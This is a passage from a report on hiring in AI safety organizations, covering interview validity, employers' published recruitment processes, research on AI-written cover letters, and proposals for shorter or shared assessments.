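A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so even the best method leaves a lot to chance. The Effective Altruism Foundation had included a mental ability test because an earlier review ranked such tests first, but newer data have reduced the estimate for them to 0.23.

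In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers against a guide. For example, an employer hiring an operations manager might ask all the finalists about a time when a payment went wrong, after deciding what a good answer would include. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer and candidate talk about whatever interests them, and may spend much of the hour on mutual friends if they have any.

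Results vary a lot around these averages. In about one workplace in ten, the coefficient for structured interviews is probably below 0.18, which is no better than that of an average unstructured interview. Whoever writes the questions has to know what the job needs, and AI safety organizations often lack experience with jobs outside research. The 2026 interviews with career changers included eight accounts of interviewers who were still learning to assess the candidate's type of work. Some of these interviewers relied heavily on questions written by AI. One organization's work test covered different skills from those the job description centred on.

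Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of five common methods, including structured interviews and ability tests, and got an average of 0.47. Combining works best when each method measures something different. Although structured interviews come first in the table, the Effective Altruism Foundation felt it had learned little from its interviews, possibly because its application form had already asked candidates about their past behaviour and their understanding of the mission.

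Applying the rankings to AI safety requires some care. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit people who can already do the job, not beginners who will learn it after they start. A knowledge test could also restore insiders' advantage while appearing fairer. In American data, the average gap between Black and white people's scores was much larger on work samples (0.67 standard deviations) than in structured interviews (0.23), so an employer that replaced interviews with blind tests might end up with a less diverse staff.

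Most importantly, the list has no figure for a trusted colleague's recommendation or for a paid work trial. It supports structured interviews over casual ones, but it doesn't show whether a director should give more weight to a test score or to a former supervisor's opinion.

Some less systematic evidence from the field suggests that tests identify good candidates whom CVs would miss. Open Philanthropy found that impressive résumés were surprisingly poor predictors of results on its work tests. One MATS mentor gives applicants a 10-hour task, finds it far more informative than their CVs, and accepts many people who look mediocre on paper. Both comparisons rely on test performance, which is only a rough guide to job performance.

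### What employers do now

Some employers have kept the work tests but dropped the long trials. For most jobs, Coefficient Giving now lists one or two paid work tests, interviews and reference checks, with no months-long trial. Its *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) explains that a person reads every application, that candidates usually take a test before any interview, and that graders don't know whose work they are marking.

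METR once ended its hiring process with a trial of a few weeks but now typically asks for about two days, according to its *Careers*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists no trial in *We’re hiring*. The research group Epoch AI also lists none in *Our Hiring Process*, which says that staff remove identifying details from parts of the application when they can.

| Employer | Tests | Interviews | Trial |
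|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | One or two, paid | Several staff, mostly remote | None listed |
| METR | Take-home and technical tests, depending on the job | Technical and behavioural | About two days in person, paid |
| Apollo Research | One task of 2 to 2.5 hours | A short call, about three one-hour interviews and one with leadership | None listed |
| Epoch AI | Screening questions taking 20 minutes to a few hours | One to three staff | None listed |

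A successful applicant to Apollo Research spends about seven hours on the hiring process after the application form, and the company aims for people to start within three months of applying. This process is much easier to fit around a job than Open Philanthropy's trial was.

These are the employers' own descriptions, and their practice may differ. They also come from organizations that have thought about recruitment enough to publish a page on it, while a group of nine people that hires once a year may have no written process.

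Organizations can also combine formal recruitment with referrals. Coefficient Giving asks well-connected people for names and pays $5,000 to anyone, inside or outside the organization, who recommends a candidate it hires. Referred candidates still have to pass its blind tests, which gives it some protection from referrers who mainly want the money. Larger bonuses seemed to make supermarket staff less choosy about whom they recommended.

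Coefficient Giving has also tried to reach people its contacts don't know. Two employees work full-time on finding applicants from a wider range of backgrounds, and in 2025 its recruiters attended conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India. Anyone can submit a résumé without applying for a particular job, and the organization first learned of several employees that way. But it received more than 2,500 of these submissions in about a year, so each sender has little chance of hearing back. A nonprofit with nine staff couldn't do much of this.

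### The cost of large applicant pools

The organization that received 670 applications for one special projects post would need less than six hours to read them at 30 seconds each, or 56 hours at five minutes each. Giving every applicant a one-hour structured interview would take 670 hours, or about four months of one person's working time. Employers therefore have to screen all applicants with their crudest method and use better methods only on the few who pass.

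A larger pool helps, but the benefit of each extra applicant shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose an employer could give everyone a structured interview of average validity and hired the top scorer. With 10 applicants, the person hired would on average do the job about 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical applicant. With 100 applicants the difference would be 1.05 standard deviations, and with 670 about 1.3. Going from 100 to 670 applicants therefore adds less than going from 10 to 100. This assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the others, but many employers say that most of theirs are not.

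Applicants put in most of the time that formal recruitment takes. The two professionals who interviewed career changers imagined 500 people each spending four hours on an application, or 2,000 hours for one job. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with almost no human effort, the rest would take 200 hours. Five of their interviewees said applications take much longer than employers estimate. One form that was supposed to take half an hour contained several essay questions.

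The worst reported case was an eight-stage process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate said more senior jobs in other industries required less. Another candidate completed weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who hadn't read any of them.

Some of this thoroughness probably has little value. If the best single method picks the better of two candidates 64% of the time, a seventh or eighth stage that repeats earlier questions is unlikely to separate two good finalists. Extra stages also leave the post empty for longer, and candidates who need income take other offers. Coefficient Giving accepts that its slow process will lose some people, and sometimes prefers that to hiring without good information. That is a reasonable choice for a funder with thousands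 of applicants, but a poor one for an organization whose projects have stopped because it has no operations manager.

### When AI writes the application

A well-tailored cover letter used to be evidence that an applicant wanted the job and thought they could get it, because writing one took an hour or two. AI can now write one in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. They measured how closely each application matched the job advert. Before AI writing tools became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as lowering their price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Workers who wrote more tailored applications had made more effort and were more likely to finish the job successfully, so employers had good reason to value tailoring. After the tools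 spread, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers became much less willing to pay for it.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to simulate an extreme case in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These employers also had little other information about ability, since workers' visible characteristics, such as their ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in it.

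Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied employers on the same site after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score, which summarizes past work on the site, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this shift could favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in the total number of hires or in pay.

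AI safety employers could easily react in the same way, and the effect on outsiders might be worse. Anyone on Freelancer.com can start building a reputation by doing a small job cheaply, and every employer sees the same score. In AI safety the nearest equivalent is a recommendation from someone the director knows. An employer who stops trusting cover letters and phones a friend instead may get better information, but only about people the friend has met. No one has measured how much this has happened, although employers interviewed in 2026 said that written applications no longer reliably showed whether someone could think clearly.

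A good cover letter may still help an applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially weak ones, but didn't win applicants more interviews, because it mostly improved the standard passages that recruiters care less about. It also found that recruiters valued an excellent human-written letter more highly when they knew that applicants were using AI, though this helps a good writer only if the recruiter can tell who wrote the letter.

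Employers have responded partly by changing their rules about AI use. Anthropic used to ask applicants not to use AI because it wanted to see their personal interest and unaided communication skills (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) instead tells them to write a first draft themselves and then use AI to improve it. They may not use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic allows it. An employer would probably struggle to enforce such a rule on someone working alone at home, and honest candidates will lose out if others ignore it.

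Coefficient Giving is trying to design tests that depend on skills AI can't easily replicate, such as judgement in complicated situations, and is experimenting with video. This may work for a while, but the tests will need frequent revision as AI improves. Apollo Research wants people who use AI tools fluently every day, so a test that banned AI would measure how candidates work without tools they would use in the job. Apollo could let candidates use AI and then ask them in an interview to defend what they handed in.

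Supervised tests in an office would be the most secure, but they would bring back the travel and visa difficulties. A live video call in which the candidate works through a problem with a future colleague is probably the best compromise for most small organizations. Each call takes about an hour of staff time, so an employer can use it only after a quicker screen.

### Making the process shorter

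*On failing to get EA jobs* lists 18 rejections, mostly in the first round. Its pseudonymous author, Ávila, later reported about nine more, along with three acceptances. Ávila asks employers to begin with a short form and to ask for more time only from applicants who get further. In the example with 500 applicants, if everyone spent half an hour on the first stage and only the best 50 did the other three and a half hours, the total would fall from 2,000 hours to 425. The employer would have less information for its first cut, but it may not have been reading the longer answers very closely anyway.

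Ávila also wants employers to state citizenship requirements clearly and publish figures on whom they have hired before. Some objected to the second idea because people without a PhD may give up if they learn that most successful applicants had one, even if the employer gave the degree no weight. Others replied that applicants deserve to know their chances. Publishing the success rates of applicants with and without a PhD would be more useful than publishing the share of hires who had one, for the same reason that the 90% figure from Open Philanthropy's round is hard to interpret. Even then, any difference might be due to skills that the job advert already asks for.

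A technology professional interviewed in 2026 suggested the bolder change of offering the job to the first candidate who meets every requirement. This would be risky when hiring a chief executive, because an outstanding one may be worth a long search. It makes more sense when 20 or more applicants seem ready to advance, because no test can reliably rank that many good candidates and the employer would lose little by stopping early. The employer would have to read applications in random order, though, or people who heard about the job early from a friend would have an advantage.

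The value of shorter work trials is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy often needed two months to decide, so it might have learned little from the four-week trials that some employers suggested to MATS. But its trialists were doing work that nobody had defined yet. An organization hiring for defined tasks, such as running payroll or reproducing an experiment, could learn a lot in two days.

A four-week trial is also awkward for candidates because it is too long to take as holiday and too short to justify resigning. When the Effective Altruism Foundation considered trials of that length and a longer application period, a reader calculated that its process would take about 17 weeks. The reader argued that only people who didn't need a job soon could manage that, and that they would still have only about an even chance of an offer. The foundation had considered letting candidates choose between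 one week and four, but the reader replied that those who could spare only one week would have less time to prove themselves. A two-day trial that employers schedule over a weekend, or pay for as a short contract, excludes fewer people.

### Sharing assessments between employers

Many people apply to several AI safety organizations, and each organization evaluates them from scratch. MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors give every fellow a standard evaluation at the end of a fellowship, covering research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows whose mentors they have never met, instead of relying on mentors they already know.

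This would work only if mentors were willing to give low marks. Mentors who like their fellows have good reason to rate them generously, and if most fellows get nine out of ten, the form will be as useless as a professor's letter. Programmes could discourage this by showing how each mentor had rated all previous fellows, so that a nine from someone who rarely gives one would stand out. An unfair evaluation would also hurt a fellow with every later employer who read it, so fellows should be able to read theirs and reply. The reform would not help people who never got into a fellowship, and it might make getting into one matter even more.

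Shared lists of strong candidates would reach more people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes a common database of applicants who nearly succeeded, and suggests that programmes could let applicants who narrowly missed out elsewhere go straight to the second round. Many application forms already ask for permission to share applicants' details, but organizations rarely make much use of it. After its 2018 round, Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers. Such an introduction gives someone the employer doesn't know something close to a referral, based on her work rather than her contacts.

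Ávila would let employers share a candidate's résumé for up to a year, but not test results or evaluations, so that one bad day doesn't affect every later application. The worry is justified. Suppose a screening test wrongly rejects half of all strong candidates. If three employers each run their own test and their mistakes are independent, one in eight strong candidates will be rejected by all three. If all three rely on the first employer's result, half will be. Employers should therefore share the names of people who did well, with their consent, and let everyone else start afresh.

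The same problem applies to joint recruitment, in which several organizations advertise together and use one set of tests. Readers of the 2026 interviews suggested this, along with lists of candidates who have already qualified and standard descriptions of common jobs. If five organizations each received the 500 four-hour applications in the earlier example, applicants would spend 10,000 hours, compared with 2,000 for a single joint round. Coefficient Giving did something similar within one organization in 2026, advertising more than ten posts across five teams in one round. Separate employers would find this harder because they would have to agree on a timetable, a pass mark and who may approach the best candidate first.

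Operations jobs seem the best place to try a shared test, because many organizations need someone who can manage budgets, contracts and staff, but few have anyone who knows how to test for these skills. Open Philanthropy's experience with GiveWell's tests suggests that a shared test can be fairer and more reliable than one a busy director writes in a week, because its designers can improve it each time they use it. It will also match any one job less closely, so each organization would still need to give finalists an interview or a short task of its own.
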